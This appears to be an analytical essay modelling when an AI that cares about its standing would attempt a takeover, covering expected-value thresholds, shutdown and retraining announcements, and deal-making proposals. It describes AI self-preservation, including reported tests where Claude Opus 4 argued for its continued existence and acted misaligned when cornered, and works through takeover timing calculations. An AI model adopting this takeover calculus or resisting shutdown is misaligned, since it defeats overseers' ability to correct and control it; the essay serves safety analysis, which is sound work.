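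An AI that values standing for its own sake, and whose odds of a successful takeover are rising, faces a choice like that of the humiliated states that waited years before attacking another state. If attacking later would repair its standing just as well, an old insult gives it no reason to hurry. Only the further humiliation it would suffer while waiting makes an early attack more attractive. A developer who insulted the AI once and then treated it well might never see a reaction, but requiring it to apologize every day would keep adding to the humiliation that favors attacking early.

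The proud persona fits the threshold model worst, because it may not have stable values for V, F and W. Carlsmith says that before an AI can seek power in the usual way, it has to choose among plans, care about results far enough in the future, and be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose. A character that lasts for one conversation may do none of these. MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh within hours and apologized the next day, which is less consistency than a takeover would require.

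The timing also depends on how long a system's concerns last. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) supposes that no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. An AI that cares only about its reward within a shorter period has no reason to join one, and might report other AIs' plans if that earned it more reward. The same should be true of a persona that wants praise from the user it is talking to. But developers can't rely on this if the persona keeps notes or loads the same character file every day, since it could then carry a grievance from one day to the next.

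### Whether anyone would be left to impress

An AI that had taken over completely would have no practical need for a good reputation among humans, because they could no longer shut it down or refuse it anything. If it also killed them, no one would be left to admire it. An AI that foresaw this might see no reason to let standing affect its plans.

The argument works well for an AI that is almost sure to win. Carlsmith points out that such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure and can choose a route to power that avoids most of what it dislikes doing. In the illustration, an attempt with a 95 percent chance of success is worth 95 to the indifferent AI, 95.5 to an AI that values having fought and lost at 10, and 94 to an AI that counts a humiliating failure as a loss of 20. All three values are far above the 40 it would get by waiting. Standing makes a difference mainly at middling odds,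 where an AI has to take the chance of losing seriously.

The argument also works for an AI that values reputation only as a tool, as long as the takeover would be complete. It is much less convincing for an AI that values standing for its own sake, because submitting would humiliate it before the takeover, while people are still there to look down on it. A man who kills the only person who despises him gains no admirer, but he no longer has to put up with the contempt. An AI could also care about its standing in its own eyes or in the eyes of an imagined audience, as people do.

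An AI that wanted human admiration would have a reason not to attack if a takeover would leave it without an audience. If losing that audience reduced the value of success from 100 to 85, the minimum probability of success at which it would attack would rise from 0.40 to 0.47. The AI might also prefer a takeover that left people alive to admire it. That would be better than extinction, but people could still lose all control over their future.

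Other AIs could be an audience too. Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent AI might not face only today's humans and institutions. Slightly weaker models might be guarding it, and competing companies' systems might be nearly as capable. If several AIs seized power together, each would need the others to believe that it kept bargains and punished cheating, so reputation would remain useful after humans had lost control.

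An AI concerned with its standing among other AIs would have reasons to attempt a takeover early and reasons to wait. If it put up with mistreatment for years, other AIs might think they could mistreat it too. If it betrayed developers who had kept their promises, it might look like an unreliable partner. The second concern seems stronger, because other AIs would understand why a weak system had obeyed people who could delete it. They could infer little from that obedience about how it would behave among equals, and more from a broken promise.

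Humans would also be able to judge the AI after a failed or partial takeover. Redwood Research proposes paying early AIs to reveal their misalignment and help with safety. Much of the payment would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept the deal. An AI that took this offer seriously would have a reason to protect its record even if it expected its developers to retire it soon. It might also hope that a later AI would reward it for helping with a takeover. Redwood thinks trading with a later AI is generally less promising than trading with humans, because the later AI doesn't exist yet and can't agree to anything.

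The missing-audience argument therefore removes only one instrumental reason to care about reputation, and only after a complete victory. An AI has to make its decision earlier, when it doesn't know whether it will win or who else will be left.

### What it costs to misjudge the motive

When developers announce a shutdown, retraining or replacement, they may overlook an AI's real concern for standing, or mistake a system that is only calculating its odds for a proud one. The two are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same behavior. In the illustration, a humiliation that the AI counts as a loss of 15 lowers its threshold for attempting a takeover to 0.25, and so does news that reduces the value of waiting from 40 to 25.

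Suppose developers think there is a 5 percent chance that a system is proud, with the threshold of about 17 percent calculated earlier, and a 95 percent chance that it is indifferent to standing. Either kind of system would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding if it attacked. If the developers publicly mock the system without changing its prospects, only a proud system attacks, so the risk of a successful takeover is 1 percent. That risk is far too high to take for the sake of a joke, and the developers could have avoided it by being polite.

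Now suppose the developers politely tell the system that they will replace it in six weeks, and leave its access unchanged until then. If the news lowers the value of waiting to 10, the indifferent system's threshold falls to 0.10, and it attacks. The proud system also attacks, because it still values having fought. The risk is now 20 percent. Developers who thought they were dealing with hurt feelings would have made the situation far more dangerous, despite their careful wording.

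They could do better by restricting its access before telling it. If this cut its chance of success to 2 percent, the indifferent system would not attack. The proud one still might, but the overall risk would be only 0.1 percent. Restricting access can alert a capable AI, so they would have to do it quickly or limit access routinely. Restricting access also shows less trust, which may humiliate a proud system, but this is worth accepting when the AI could do serious harm.

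When developers shut a system down permanently, courtesy is useful alongside security but should not replace it. Developers can avoid ridiculing the system, explain their reasons and let it object through a channel they control. They should be much more careful about offering extra time or access to spare its feelings, since it may only be pretending to be insulted.

An AI system that resists replacement may mind losing its position, or it may mind losing influence over what happens next. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in misaligned behavior when the test left it no other option. The effect of the successor's values fits a concern for goals better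 than wounded pride. Researchers could separate the two motives by varying both the successor's values and whether it was described as a more admired model.

Anthropic responded with measures that might help under either explanation. It promised to keep the weights of publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Keeping the weights makes replacement less final, which raises W if the model thinks it may run again. An interview could make the process feel less dismissive. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for better support for users who valued particular models.

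The company went further when it retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users could still talk to the model, and it got a blog after it said it wanted to share its reflections. Opus 3 said in an interview that it was at peace with its retirement, but Anthropic cautions that such interviews are imperfect evidence of what a model wants, because the context and the model's trust in the company can affect its answers. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model. If a later model cared about rank, it might see an ordinary retirement as a slight because Opus 3 was treated better.

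Retraining is the hardest of these events to soften, because an AI indifferent to standing may attack to keep its goals and a proud AI may object to being corrected. Developers can tell the proud AI that correction is routine and doesn't diminish it. The indifferent AI will care only about which goals will change and whether it can prevent the change. Keeping the date secret gives it less opportunity to act, but could make AIs trust their developers less. As a compromise, developers could say openly that they may retrain or replace any model, without announcing the exact date.

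Misjudging an AI's motive also affects attempts to buy its cooperation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a modest but likely payment to a less likely takeover. In its main example, an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay it what they promise. A failed takeover is worth nothing to this AI, and extra money quickly loses its appeal, so it values about $394 almost as much as a successful takeover. A promise of that amount is enough to make it cooperate.

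But if cooperating also costs the AI 0.02 in standing, no payment is enough, because even unlimited money would make cooperation worth only 0.49, less than the 0.50 it expects from rebellion. If the AI instead thought there was a 90 percent chance of payment, it would need about $81 without the loss of standing and $86 with it. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly because real AIs may not behave exactly as its model predicts. Paying more would not work in the first case, but giving the AI more reason to trust that it will be paid would solve the problem cheaply.

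Giving an AI the respect or approval it seems to want can also backfire. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* warns that if an AI has both harmless wishes and an ambition to disempower its developers, satisfying the wishes may leave it freer to pursue the ambition. A developer might mistake a drop in complaints for a sign that the system had become safer. So a system's calm acceptance of a respectful farewell isn't a reason to relax its controls before the shutdown is complete.
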